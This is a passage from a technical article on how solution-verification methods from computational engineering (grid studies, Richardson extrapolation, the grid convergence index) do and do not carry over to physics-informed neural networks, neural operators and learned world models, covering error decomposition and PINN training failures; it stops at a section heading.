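# Numerical error in learned models: optimization error, seed variance and underspecification in place of solution verification

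## What does solution verification do, and why can it not be applied unchanged to a learned model?

Solution verification estimates how far a computed result lies from the exact solution of the stated equations. It is used in computational engineering, where programs predict the airflow over a wing or the stress in a bracket by solving differential equations approximately on a grid of points. The usual method is to repeat the calculation on finer grids and see how much the answer changes. Neural networks now replace the solver in some of this work. They also make numerical errors, but they have no grid spacing that controls the size of those errors. The error depends instead on the training data, the size of the network and where training stopped, and no method for measuring it is as well established as grid refinement.

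### Verification, validation and numerical error

Verification and validation mean much the same thing in everyday English, but engineers distinguish them. Verification is the mathematical task of checking whether a program solved its equations correctly. Validation is the physical task of comparing results with experiments to see whether those equations describe the real object. Roy's 2004 survey, *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, treats the two as separate tasks, and a simulation can pass one while failing the other, as when a very precise solution of a poor turbulence model predicts the flow poorly.

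Verification has two parts. Code verification is the search for programming mistakes. Roy recommends the method of manufactured solutions, in which the tester picks a formula, substitutes it into the equations to find the source term that would make it the exact solution, and runs the program with that term added. Since the tester knows the exact answer, a bug shows up as an error that fails to shrink at the expected rate on finer grids. A team does this roughly once for each set of program options. Solution verification comes afterwards, and Roy recommends repeating it for every simulation that differs significantly from earlier ones, because each run has its own error. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) adds that an error estimate makes sense only for a named quantity of interest, such as an average pressure. The same run can be accurate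 for an average but inaccurate for a steep local gradient.

Several errors separate a computed number from the exact one. Round-off error comes from storing numbers with finitely many digits, so that in single precision 3.0 × (1.0/3.0) often comes out as 0.9999999. Iterative error arises because solvers repeatedly improve an approximate answer to a large system of equations and stop before reaching the exact one. Discretization error comes from replacing the continuous equations with a finite grid or time step, and it would remain even if the arithmetic were exact and the solver ran to convergence.

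Grid studies measure discretization error, and they work only if the other errors are too small to affect the measurement. Roy's rule is to keep round-off and iterative error at least 100 times smaller than discretization error. Roy also warns against judging an iteration by how little the answer changes between steps, since a stalled iteration changes very little and looks finished. The residual, which measures how far the current answer is from satisfying the discretized equations, is a better guide. In the fluid-flow tests Roy reports, it closely followed the true iterative error.

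### Richardson extrapolation and the grid convergence index

A grid study rests on one assumption about how the error behaves. If $h$ is the grid spacing and $f(h)$ is the computed quantity, then for a smooth solution

$$f(h) = f_{\text{exact}} + g\,h^p + \text{smaller terms}.$$

Here $g$ is an unknown constant and $p$ is the order of accuracy. For a second-order method $p = 2$, so halving the spacing divides the error by four. Mathematical analysis of the method gives the formal order, the value of $p$ that the method should reach. The asymptotic range is the range of spacings fine enough for the $h^p$ term to dominate the other error terms.

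Inside that range there are three unknowns ($f_{\text{exact}}$, $g$ and $p$), so three runs are enough to solve for them. Let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ be the results on the fine, medium and coarse grids, with the spacing growing by a constant factor $r$ from each grid to the next. The observed order is

$$p = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{f_3 - f_2}{f_2 - f_1}\right)}{\ln r},$$

and the estimate of the exact value is

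$$f_{\text{exact}} \approx f_1 + \frac{f_1 - f_2}{r^p - 1}.$$

The second formula is Richardson extrapolation, after Lewis Fry Richardson, who used it to sharpen hand-calculated stresses in a masonry dam. In 1994 Patrick Roache turned it into a standard error band, the grid convergence index (GCI):

$$\text{GCI} = \frac{F_s}{r^p - 1}\left|\frac{f_2 - f_1}{f_1}\right|,$$

where $F_s$ is a safety factor.

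For example, with a refinement ratio of 2, the results from coarse to fine might be 0.920, 0.980 and 0.995. The first refinement changes the result by 0.060 and the second by 0.015. The ratio of these changes is 4, so the observed order is $\ln 4 / \ln 2 = 2$. Richardson extrapolation gives $0.995 + 0.015/3 = 1.000$, so the estimated error of the finest result is 0.005. With a safety factor of 1.25, the error band is 0.00625 either side of 0.995, or about 0.63% of it. The calculation does not need the exact solution. Szabó, an engineer whose company sells finite-element software, argues to sceptical colleagues that the exact value does not depend on the mesh, so a converging sequence of results is enough to estimate it.

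The difference between results on two grids is a poor measure of the error unless the factor $r^p - 1$ is taken into account. In Roy's example, the results differ by 5%. The estimated error is 0.71% if the method is third-order and $r = 2$, but 9.1% if it is first-order and $r = 1.5$.

The safety factor is needed because the true value is as likely to lie beyond the extrapolated one as short of it, so a factor of 1 gives only about 50% confidence. Roache recommends 3 when there are two grids and the order is assumed, and 1.25 when three grids give an observed order that matches the formal one. Roy calls the result an error band, a range that probably contains the error. He reserves "error estimate" for a single most likely value and "error bound" for a guaranteed limit on the error. The National Research Council found in 2012 that tight two-sided bounds existed for linear elliptic equations,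 such as the one for steady heat conduction, but were lacking for more complicated problems, so most engineers were working with bands. They also use this band as the numerical uncertainty $u_{\text{num}}$ when they compare their results with experiments.

Real grid studies are less tidy than the example. In NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on NASA's website, three grids give pressure recoveries of 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 for an engine inlet. The observed order is 1.786 against a theoretical 2, the extrapolated value is 0.97130 and the GCI is 0.103%. The tutorial also includes a check for the asymptotic range: the GCI of the two coarser grids, divided by $r^p$ times the GCI of the two finer ones, should be near 1. Here it is 1.002. However, when $p$ comes from the same three results, this ratio reduces algebraically to $f_1/f_2$, which is near 1 whenever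 the two finest answers are close. Comparing the observed order with the theoretical order is a more demanding test.

*Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) describes a case where that comparison mattered. The task was to compute the electrical impedance of an electrode in heart tissue, which is about 93.9503 ohms. On meshes without extra refinement at the electrode's corners, the results converged steadily, but at an observed order of only 1.09 with quadratic elements. The GCI band with a safety factor of 1.25 ended at 93.9499 ohms and just missed the true value, while a factor of 3 would have covered it. Roy cautions that far outside the asymptotic range, no safety factor is sure to be large enough. A grid study also cannot detect that a program is converging to the solution of the wrong equations, as Dovelos shows with several buggy solvers. The classical method can therefore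 fail, but engineers know how to look for the conditions under which it does.

### The kinds of learned model

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position and a time as input and returns the value of the solution there. Training adjusts the network until it roughly satisfies the boundary and initial conditions, and the differential equation at a finite set of collocation points. In the basic form, each trained network represents the solution of one problem.

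A surrogate is a trained network that engineers use in place of a simulation, usually for a whole family of problems. One prominent type, the neural operator, maps an entire input function, such as the permeability of rock across a region, to an entire solution function, such as the pressure. Developers usually train it on examples from a conventional solver. Some of the surrogates that Dovelos tested instead predict only the coefficients of a small set of precomputed field patterns. The solution is the sum of these patterns, weighted by the coefficients.

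A learned world model predicts the next state of a system, then uses that prediction as input for the next one. In *Hybrid Neural World Models*, Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026) trained such networks on solver output for spreading chemical fronts, gas flow with shocks, and a ball bouncing in a box. Each network predicts the state at a chosen future time in one pass, and the user can feed its output back in to predict further ahead.

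Error estimation depends less on the type of network than on whether the governing equation is known. If it is, a modeller can substitute the network's output into the equation and compute a residual. This works for a PINN, and it can also work for a neural operator trained only on solver data, provided its output is smooth enough or fine enough to differentiate. A small residual does not necessarily mean a small error, as *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) points out, but it is some evidence about the specific output being checked.

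A world model trained on camera footage or machine logs offers no such evidence. It has no stated equation, so there is no exact solution to measure its error against, and the only reference is the behaviour of the real system. This makes verification hard to distinguish from validation. According to Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate*, simulation models start from physics and use data to calibrate a few parameters, whereas machine-learned models depend primarily on data.

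Models trained on solver output do have an underlying equation, but their training examples carry the solver's discretization error, and a network that imitated a coarse-grid solver perfectly would inherit it. Lakshmanan and Chopra tested whether a Richardson study of the solver could estimate the network's error on the gas-flow problem. They ran the solver at its normal time step and at half that step, and checked whether the difference flagged the cases where the network was most wrong. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a bad case ranks above a good one, so 0.5 is guessing. The Richardson signal scored about 0.88 at two steps, the shortest horizon they report, but between 0.38 and 0.53 from four steps onward. They attribute the low scores to the network's errors gathering at shocks, where the smoothness assumption behind Richardson extrapolation fails. This is one test on one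 system, but there was little reason to expect the solver's truncation error to track the network's errors.

### Running a network on a finer grid

Solution verification seems possible for neural operators, because they accept inputs and return outputs on grids of different resolution. One could train a neural operator, run it on three successively finer grids and apply the formulas above.

Evaluating a trained network on successively finer grids produces an error curve, but the curve does not show whether the network's answer is correct. *Stability and Discretization Error of State Space Model Neural Operators* (2026) includes an experiment of roughly this form, which measures error against the same network on a very fine grid. For slowly varying inputs, the discretization error fell cleanly as the evaluation grid became finer. For rapidly oscillating inputs, it stayed on a plateau until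 the grid could resolve the oscillations, and then fell. Such a plot looks like a grid convergence study, but a badly trained network can also converge in this way to a wrong answer. *Operator Learning* (2025) likewise distinguishes the error of evaluating a fixed network on a finite grid from the error that enters while the network learns from gridded data.

Accuracy against the true solution can get worse on grids other than the training grid. Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, trained Fourier neural operators, a widely used type of neural operator, at one resolution and tested them at others. The loss barely varied across test resolutions for Darcy flow (seepage through a porous material), but it varied about twofold for the Burgers equation and tenfold for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.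 In another test, they changed only how densely they sampled the data, not its content, and the networks still produced high-frequency patterns that were absent from the data.

Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, proved that more data cannot always repair this. They constructed a family of very simple linear operators for which a single training example is enough to get zero error on the training grid. On a grid $m$ times finer, every learning method has, for some operator in the family, an expected squared error of at least

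$$\frac{a^2}{4}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right),$$

where $a$ is a lower limit on the size of the input function. Unlimited training data does not lower this floor. Doubling the resolution gives a floor of $a^2/8$ and quadrupling it gives $3a^2/16$, so in this construction the guaranteed minimum error rises as the grid gets finer. The proof relies on solutions that can do anything at all between the training points. If both the true and the predicted solutions vary smoothly enough, Subedi and Tewari show that the fine-grid error is at most the coarse-grid error plus a term for the gaps between points. Many physical problems meet that condition. Even so, refinement leaves the coarse-grid error where it was, and that is the part an engineer most needs to know.

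### What Jakeman and colleagues recommend

Refining the model instead of the evaluation grid would mean training a series of larger networks on more data. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) consider Richardson extrapolation hard to transfer to scientific machine learning. One reason is that a network of a given size can represent some solutions well and others poorly, and there is rarely a dependable counterpart to $h^p$ for how fast this expressivity improves with size. Training also uses finitely many examples or points, which adds sampling error. Finally, training is a nonconvex optimization problem, so it can settle in one of many local solutions, and a larger network may settle in a worse one than a smaller network did.

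Suppose three networks of increasing size give 0.980, 0.995 and 0.988 for the same quantity. The answer rises and then falls, so the ratio of successive changes is negative. Its logarithm is undefined, and no observed order can be calculated. In a grid study, this would be a sign that the grids were too coarse. Here it could mean that the networks are too small, but it could equally mean that the third training run went badly, and the three values alone aren't enough to tell which.

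The usual evidence in machine learning is the error on a held-out test set, examples that the network did not see in training. Jakeman and colleagues call this insufficient. A test score combines all the sources of error, and does not show which one a modeller should reduce or what a second training run would have scored. It is also an average over many inputs. Like code verification, it is evidence about performance on a class of problems, whereas the engineer wants the error of one answer. Dovelos makes a similar objection to conformal prediction, a method that uses errors on held-out examples to draw an interval around each new prediction. The intervals are guaranteed to contain the true value at a chosen rate, but only on average and for inputs that resemble the held-out ones. When Dovelos moved outside a surrogate's training range, intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% contained the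 true value in none of 14 tests.

Jakeman and colleagues instead recommend sensitivity tests, which involve varying the training data, the network's architecture and the random initialization, and reporting how much the error changes. These tests are sensible and need little compute for small networks, but they do not replace the GCI. They show how much a result depends on arbitrary choices. If every version of the network misses the same shock, however, the results will agree and all be wrong.

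A real substitute for solution verification would have to estimate the error of the particular trained model in use, not just the average error for models of its kind. It would also need results that change regularly enough under refinement to extrapolate. The hardest requirement is a known way to reduce the error. For a consistent and stable grid method, we know from theory, before the first run, that making $h$ smaller reduces the error. For a network, we can add parameters, add data or train longer, but none of these is sure to help while the others stay fixed.

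## Where does the error of a trained network come from?

Adding parameters, adding data and training for longer affect different parts of a network's error. De Ryck and Mishra (2024) review the mathematics of these parts for physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) in *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models*. Approximation error is the error of the best network of the given size. Sampling error comes from checking the equation at only finitely many points. Optimization error remains because training did not reach the best parameters. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), a text for doctoral students, uses the same split. Theorists know a good deal about the first two parts, but much less about optimization error.

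### The loss and its three-part split

A PINN is a function $u_\theta(x,t)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network. Take heat flow along a rod whose ends stay at temperature zero and whose starting temperature is $\bar u(x)$. The exact solution $u$ satisfies $\partial_t u = \partial_{xx} u$. If all points of a kind carry equal weight, training tries to minimize the loss

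$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{i=1}^{N_0} |u_\theta(x_i,0)-\bar u(x_i)|^2 + \frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{j=1}^{N_b} |u_\theta(x_j,t_j)|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |\partial_t u_\theta-\partial_{xx}u_\theta|^2(x_n,t_n).$$

The first sum is the mismatch with the starting temperature, the second is the mismatch at the two ends, and the third is the residual of the heat equation at $N$ collocation points. The modeller chooses the weight $\lambda$. The loss contains no values of the exact solution inside the rod, so training needs no simulation data.

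Let $\mathcal{E}(\theta)$ be the distance between the network and the exact solution, which is what an engineer wants to know. Let $R(\theta)$ be the size of the residual over the whole domain, including the initial and boundary mismatches, and let $R_N(\theta) = \sqrt{J(\theta)}$ be the size of the same residual at just the training points. The training program reports only $R_N$.

Write $\theta^*$ for the parameters that training found and $\hat\theta$ for those of the best network of that size. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

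$$R(\theta^*) = \underbrace{R(\hat\theta)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R_N(\theta^*) - R_N(\hat\theta)}_{\text{optimization}} + \underbrace{\big[R(\theta^*) - R_N(\theta^*)\big] + \big[R_N(\hat\theta) - R(\hat\theta)\big]}_{\text{sampling}}.$$

The sampling part is at most twice the largest gap between $R$ and $R_N$ over all networks of that size. To bound the error itself rather than the residual, De Ryck and Mishra assume the equation is stable, meaning that $\mathcal{E}(\theta) \le C\,R(\theta)^a$ for some positive constants $C$ and $a$.

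### Counterparts in a grid-based solver

Approximation error is the closest counterpart to discretization error, since both come from describing a continuous solution with finitely many numbers. Theory gives the rate at which a grid method's computed answer improves as the spacing shrinks, but for networks the rate applies to the best network of each size, which training may not find.

Sampling error resembles the error a finite-element program makes when it integrates numerically over each element. The integration error rarely troubles engineers, because each element has its own integration points, so refining the grid adds more of both. In a PINN, the modeller sets the network size and the number of collocation points separately. A larger network trained on the same points can satisfy the equation at all of them but violate it in between.

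Optimization error corresponds to iterative error, but this is the weakest of the correspondences. For a linear equation, a grid solver solves a linear system with one solution, and more iterations normally bring the answer as close to that solution as round-off allows. An engineer can therefore follow Roy's rule of keeping iterative error 100 times smaller than discretization error. There is no such assurance for a PINN, because its loss is nonconvex and training can end in a different local minimum from each starting point. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the optimization error is small. The modeller can't calculate that error by subtraction either, because $R_N(\hat\theta)$ is unknown.

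### From training loss to solution error

Mishra and Molinaro (2021), in *Estimates on the generalization error of Physics Informed Neural Networks (PINNs)*, proved a bound on the solution error in terms of the training loss. (They use "generalization error" for $\mathcal{E}$, whereas De Ryck and Mishra use it for $R$.) Write the problem as $\mathcal{D}(u) = f$, where $\mathcal{D}$ includes the initial and boundary conditions, and let $u^*$ be the trained network. The proof has four steps, given here for mean-square errors:

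1. The residual is $r = \mathcal{D}(u^*) - f$. Since $f = \mathcal{D}(u)$, it is also $\mathcal{D}(u^*) - \mathcal{D}(u)$.
2. Stability of the equation gives $\|u - u^*\| \le C_{\text{pde}}\,\|\mathcal{D}(u) - \mathcal{D}(u^*)\| = C_{\text{pde}}\,\|r\|$.
3. The training loss is a quadrature rule, a weighted sum over points that approximates the integral $\|r\|^2$. If the rule has order $\alpha$, then $\|r\|^2 \le J(\theta^*) + C_{\text{quad}}N^{-\alpha}$.
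4. Taking square roots and combining the steps gives

$$\mathcal{E} \le C_{\text{pde}}\sqrt{J(\theta^*)} + C_{\text{pde}}\sqrt{C_{\text{quad}}}\;N^{-\alpha/2}.$$

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The equation has exactly one solution for each permitted source $f$, and both $f$ and $\mathcal{D}(u)$ have finite size.
- The stability inequality in step 2 holds. Its constant may depend on the sizes of $u$ and $u^*$ and of their derivatives.
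- The exact solution and the network are both smooth enough for that inequality to apply. ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, may fail this condition, while networks built from the smooth function tanh pass it.
- The residual is smooth enough for the quadrature rule to reach its stated order.

The bound applies to any sufficiently smooth function, because the proof does not use the fact that $u^*$ is a neural network. It therefore holds whether or not training went well, and bad training shows up as a large $J$. This makes the bound more useful for checking a particular result than a theorem about ideal networks would be.

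The loss $J$ is available after training, but the constants are harder to obtain. For the heat equation with an added reaction term whose slope never exceeds $C_f$, over a time $T$, Mishra and Molinaro derive the factor

$$C_1 = \sqrt{T + (1+2C_f)\,T^2 e^{(1+2C_f)T}},$$

which anyone can calculate in advance. It is about 1.93 for plain heat flow with $T = 1$, but about 16,000 for $C_f = 1$ and $T = 5$. A second factor, on the boundary term, contains the largest first derivatives of the exact solution at the boundary, which are generally unknown. The boundary mismatch also enters through its square root, so a mismatch of 0.0001 contributes 0.01 before the constants multiply it. A modeller can remove this term by building the network so that it satisfies the boundary conditions exactly. That still leaves $C_{\text{quad}}$, which depends on derivatives of the trained network's own residual.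 It is computable in principle, but the abstract theorem supplies no number for it.

When the collocation points are random, the usual error formula for random sampling does not apply, because the network has adapted to those points. Mishra and Molinaro instead use additional validation points and bound the average error over many random training sets, which is weaker than a bound for one network. They tested this bound on a one-dimensional heat problem with a known solution, using 30 random training sets for each number of points. The bound fell along with the true error as they added points, but it was almost a thousand times the true error. At that ratio, a network with a true error of 0.01% would have a bound of about 10%.

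The training loss was more informative as a relative measure. Mishra and Molinaro trained networks with 360 combinations of architecture and training settings on the same problem, and the solution error often varied by two or three orders of magnitude. Runs with a low training error generally had a low solution error as well. This suggests that training error can help choose between networks on a well-behaved equation, but it doesn't quantify the solution error of the chosen network.

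Stability can also fail altogether. De Ryck and Mishra describe a high-dimensional Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, a type used in optimal control, for which a function can have an arbitrarily small mean-square residual and still be arbitrarily far from the solution.

### How large the network has to be

A network can match the values of a function well and its derivatives badly. Hong, Siegel and Xu (2021), in *A Priori Analysis of Stable Neural Network Solutions to Numerical PDEs*, give a simple example built from three ReLU units, where $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(x,0)$:

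$$\text{ReLU}(x+\varepsilon) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x-\varepsilon).$$

This is a triangular bump of height $\varepsilon$ whose sides have slopes $1$ and $-1$. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ makes the bump negligible in value but doesn't change its slopes. A PINN's loss contains derivatives, so approximation results for PINNs have to control the error in the derivatives too.

For a function with $s$ bounded derivatives in $d$ dimensions, De Ryck and Mishra give a result for tanh networks with two hidden layers of width $W$. Some such network matches the function and its first $k$ derivatives to within a constant times

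$$(\ln cW)^k\; W^{-(s-k)/d},$$

where $c$ is another constant. Apart from the logarithm, an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes a width of about $\varepsilon^{-d/(s-k)}$. (The review prints this exponent upside down in its discussion, but this is what the stated rate implies.) Consider a second-order equation, so $k = 2$, whose solution has four bounded derivatives. In three dimensions, counting time as one, ten times the accuracy takes a network about 32 times as wide. In ten dimensions it takes one 100,000 times as wide. If the ten-dimensional solution had twelve bounded derivatives, a tenfold increase would be enough.

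This growth with dimension is the curse of dimensionality, and some equations escape it. De Ryck and Mishra report proofs for the heat equation and the Black–Scholes equation of finance, among others, in which the required network size grows only polynomially with dimension. The proofs assume that a network of moderate size can represent the initial condition. Another route uses Barron functions, whose high-frequency content is limited in a particular way. For these, a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons can reach an error of

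$$\frac{6\log m + 30}{\sqrt m}$$

times a norm of the function. The rate does not depend on dimension, although the norm may. The constants are large: with natural logarithms, the factor is 0.85 for 10,000 neurons and 0.11 for a million.

PINNs have performed well in high dimensions on at least one easy problem. Mishra and Molinaro used them to solve a heat equation whose exact solution is a simple quadratic, and the relative error rose from 0.0035% in one dimension to 2.6% in 100. Shocks are harder because a discontinuous solution has no derivative at the jump, so the pointwise residual is undefined there. De Ryck and Mishra show that networks can still approximate such solutions on average, but training them requires a loss based on an integral form of the equation.

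### Training as the bottleneck

Suppose the network is large enough and the collocation points dense enough that the approximation error and the largest gap between $R$ and $R_N$ are each below $\varepsilon$. If training finds the global minimum of the loss, the optimization term is zero or negative, and the total error is at most $C(3\varepsilon)^a$. De Ryck and Mishra use this argument to derive a priori error bounds, which can be stated before any network is trained.

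Their theorem for the Navier–Stokes equations requires the solution to have more than 102 square-integrable derivatives in three space dimensions. It also requires at least $\varepsilon^{-8}$ interior collocation points, which is $10^{16}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and practical PINNs use far fewer points. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the global minimum.

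De Ryck and Mishra conclude that this last assumption is the weak one, and call training the "key bottleneck" of the field. Part of their case is a calculation that does not depend on bad local minima. They approximate the solution of the one-dimensional Poisson equation, in which the second derivative of $u$ equals a given function, by a sum of sines and cosines up to frequency $K$. Differentiating a wave of frequency $k$ twice multiplies it by $k^2$, and the squared residual turns that into $k^4$. The loss is therefore at least $K^4$ times as steep in some directions as in others. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress in the shallow ones very slow. The number of steps grows in proportion to

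$$\kappa \ln(1/\varepsilon), \qquad \kappa \ge K^4,$$

where $\kappa$ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest steepness to the smallest. Doubling the highest frequency makes this lower limit 16 times as large.

Dividing each wave by $k^2$ beforehand keeps $\kappa$ below a fixed limit for every $K$. This standard technique from numerical analysis, called preconditioning, made training fast in their test. The calculation is exact for sums of fixed waves and approximate for very wide networks, which behave almost linearly during training. For ordinary networks, it plausibly explains why training is slow, but it doesn't bound the error that remains at the end.

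Hong and colleagues bound the optimization error by replacing gradient descent with a greedy algorithm. The algorithm builds a network with one hidden layer by adding neurons one at a time, each chosen to reduce the loss most steeply. It applies to a class of linear elliptic equations and minimizes an energy instead of a squared residual. After $n$ steps, the loss exceeds the best value within the permitted class by at most a constant divided by $n$. One analysis therefore covers approximation, sampling and optimization together. It assumes that the computer can find a nearly best neuron at every step. That search is also nonconvex, though much smaller than training the whole network. The guarantee does not extend to the deep, gradient-trained networks that most people mean by a PINN.

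### Networks that exist and networks that samples can find

Even with perfect optimization, training could not find every good network. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, considered functions that ReLU networks with $n$ nonzero weights can approximate with an error of at most $n^{-\alpha}$. They asked how well any algorithm can recover such a function from its values at $m$ points, even if the algorithm can choose the points at random and use unlimited computing time.

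If the goal is a small error everywhere, the guaranteed error cannot fall faster than about $m^{-1/d}$, however large $\alpha$ is. Guaranteeing an error of $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ samples. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that means about a million samples in three dimensions and $10^{12}$ in six. This limit arises because a few ReLU units can form a narrow spike between the sample points, so two functions with efficient networks can agree on all the data and differ elsewhere. By contrast, if polynomials approximate a function quickly, an algorithm can also recover it quickly from samples.

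The gap is smaller for mean-square error, so an engineer who needs an average temperature is in a better position than one who needs the peak stress. Grohs and Voigtlaender show that no algorithm can converge faster than $m^{-3/2}$, but that some algorithm achieves a rate close to $m^{-1/2}$ in any dimension when $\alpha$ is large. They do not show that this algorithm runs fast enough to use.

These worst-case results assume that the algorithm has no information about the function except that networks approximate it well. A PINN also uses the differential equation, so the theorem does not directly limit it. The theorem is more relevant to surrogates that learn from solver output. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) extends the gap to neural operators, including the Fourier neural operator, and proves limits on how fast any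 learning method can improve as the number of samples grows.

### Surrogates trained on simulation data

For a surrogate trained only on examples, the loss compares its predictions with solutions directly. No stability constant is needed to turn a residual into an error. The approximation and optimization terms keep their meaning, while sampling error now comes from having finitely many examples. De Ryck and Mishra give a general bound for this case. For a network with $n$ parameters and $M$ independent random examples, the expected squared error on new inputs is at most the expected squared training error plus

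$$\sqrt{\frac{2c^2(n+1)}{M}\,\ln\!\big(B\Lambda\sqrt M\big)}.$$

Here $c$ is an upper limit on the squared errors, $B$ is a limit on the size of the parameters, and $\Lambda$ measures how sharply the squared errors can change with the parameters. With 10,000 parameters, $c = 1$ and a logarithm of 40, reducing this term to 0.01, which corresponds to an error of 0.1, would take about eight billion examples. Surrogates usually train on far fewer, so a bound of this kind can't explain or certify their accuracy. A held-out test set gives a much tighter estimate of the average error.

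The test set has a blind spot, however, if it comes from the same solver as the training data. Let $G$ be the map from inputs to exact solutions, $G_h$ the map that the solver computes on a grid of spacing $h$, and $G_\theta$ the surrogate. The triangle inequality gives

$$\|G - G_\theta\| \le \|G - G_h\| + \|G_h - G_\theta\|.$$

The test score estimates only $\|G_h - G_\theta\|$. If the solver is off by 3% and the surrogate differs from the solver by 1%, the surrogate's true error is between 2% and 4%, but the test score is 1%. More examples from the same grid do not remove the solver's error, because a network that learns them better moves closer to $G_h$.

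Solution verification applies in the usual way only to the error inherited from the solver. The modeller can run a grid study on some of the training cases and report the resulting error band separately from the test error. These should include the hardest cases, since a grid that is fine enough for some inputs may be too coarse for others. The band does not cover $\|G_h - G_\theta\|$, the distance between the surrogate and the solver.

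### Why a priori bounds do not verify a trained network

Grid methods also rely on a priori theory, but engineers can test it by comparing the observed order of convergence with the formal one. The approximation theorems for networks cannot be tested this way. They give a rate for the best network of each size, so trained networks that improve more slowly with size do not contradict them, because poor training may be the cause.

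Many of the bounds also leave their constants unspecified or include derivatives of the unknown solution. Others hold on average over random training sets, so the error for a particular set can exceed the bound. The bounds help in deciding whether a PINN is a reasonable choice for a problem and which equations or dimensions are likely to cause trouble, but they don't give the error of the network from a particular run.

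The Mishra and Molinaro estimate comes closer, because it uses the loss the network reached. Suppose $\sqrt{J}$ is 0.001 and the collocation points are dense enough to neglect the quadrature term. If the stability constant $C_{\text{pde}}$ is 2, the error is at most 0.002, but if it is 2,000, the bound is 2, which is useless for a solution of size 1. Verifying the network would require a numerical value for the stability constant and a guaranteed bound on the residual between the collocation points.

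## Is optimization the main source of error in physics-informed networks?

Optimization error is often the largest part of a PINN's error, but not always. Since 2021, researchers have argued over why some PINNs are badly wrong even though training appears to finish normally. They have blamed unbalanced loss terms, ill-conditioning, rounding error and, most recently, too few collocation points. Having too few points causes sampling error, which a better optimizer can't fix.

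### A network that returns zero

The standard example is one-dimensional convection, in which a wave moves at constant speed $\beta$ without changing shape:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \beta\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0, \qquad u(x,0) = \sin x, \qquad u(0,t) = u(2\pi,t).$$

Here $x$ runs from 0 to $2\pi$ and $t$ from 0 to 1, and the exact solution is $\sin(x-\beta t)$. A PINN solves this problem easily when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 50$, it typically reproduces the sine wave near the starting time and returns nearly zero over most of the domain.

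The zero function is an easy wrong answer to reach because it satisfies the convection equation and the periodic boundary condition exactly and violates only the initial condition. A function that matches $\sin x$ at $t=0$ and then quickly decays to zero has a nonzero residual only during the decay.

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) made this a benchmark in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*. They trained a four-layer network with 50 neurons per layer on randomly placed collocation points, using L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss from its recent steps. They tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 2 and averaged the errors over at least ten random seeds. The relative error was 75% at $\beta=20$, 90% at $\beta=30$ and 96% at $\beta=40$.

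They then kept the architecture and changed the training method. In curriculum training, the network first learns the problem at a low speed, and its weights then initialize training at a slightly higher speed. This reduced the three errors to 1.0%, 2.0% and 5.3%. For a reaction–diffusion equation with both coefficients set to 5, they divided the time interval into segments of 0.1 and trained on one segment after another. With the same total number of collocation points, the error fell from 93.5% to 2.4%.

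These results rule out approximation error as the main cause, since the same architecture could represent the solution well. Krishnapriyan and colleagues concluded that the optimizer got stuck in a local minimum with a high loss. They supported this with plots of the loss around the trained parameters, which were smooth at $\beta=1$ and increasingly rugged at higher speeds. The plots are weaker evidence than the curriculum results, because they show only two directions in a parameter space with several thousand dimensions. The curriculum results don't prove that the optimizer got stuck either. If many different networks fit the collocation points equally well, a new starting point can change which one training finds, even when the optimizer works perfectly.

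### Unbalanced loss terms and spectral bias

If one term of a PINN's loss is much larger than the others, the optimizer mostly reduces that term. The survey *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists conflicts between the gradients of the loss terms among common training failures.

The convection problem shows how large the imbalance can be. Suppose that early in training the network has learned the starting wave but not its motion, so it returns $\sin x$ at all times. Its residual is $\beta\cos x$, which has a mean square of 1,250 at $\beta=50$. A network that returns zero everywhere has no residual and a mean-square starting mismatch of only 0.5. With equal weights on the terms, its loss is 2,500 times smaller than that of the stationary wave.

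Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that changing the weights of the loss terms altered the error but did not fix the failure. Reducing the weight on the residual made the loss surface smoother, but the resulting solutions no longer satisfied the equation.

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn slowly varying components of a function before rapidly oscillating ones. Morrow, Fu and colleagues (2026) summarize the usual explanation, which comes from the theory of very wide networks, in *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning*. Each component of the error shrinks at its own rate during training, and the slowly varying components typically shrink fastest. A fixed point in the domain goes through about a sixth of an oscillation at $\beta=1$ and eight oscillations at $\beta=50$.

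The solution is reachable under either explanation. In *LIGO-PINN*, Anurag, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) changed only the starting weights, which they learned from convection problems with speeds between 5 and 25. At $\beta=70$, a network with these weights closely matched the exact solution, while a randomly initialized one failed. The computing effort was comparable, since the random network trained for 56,000 epochs and the other for 50,000, after 6,000 iterations spent learning its starting weights.

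### Ill-conditioning

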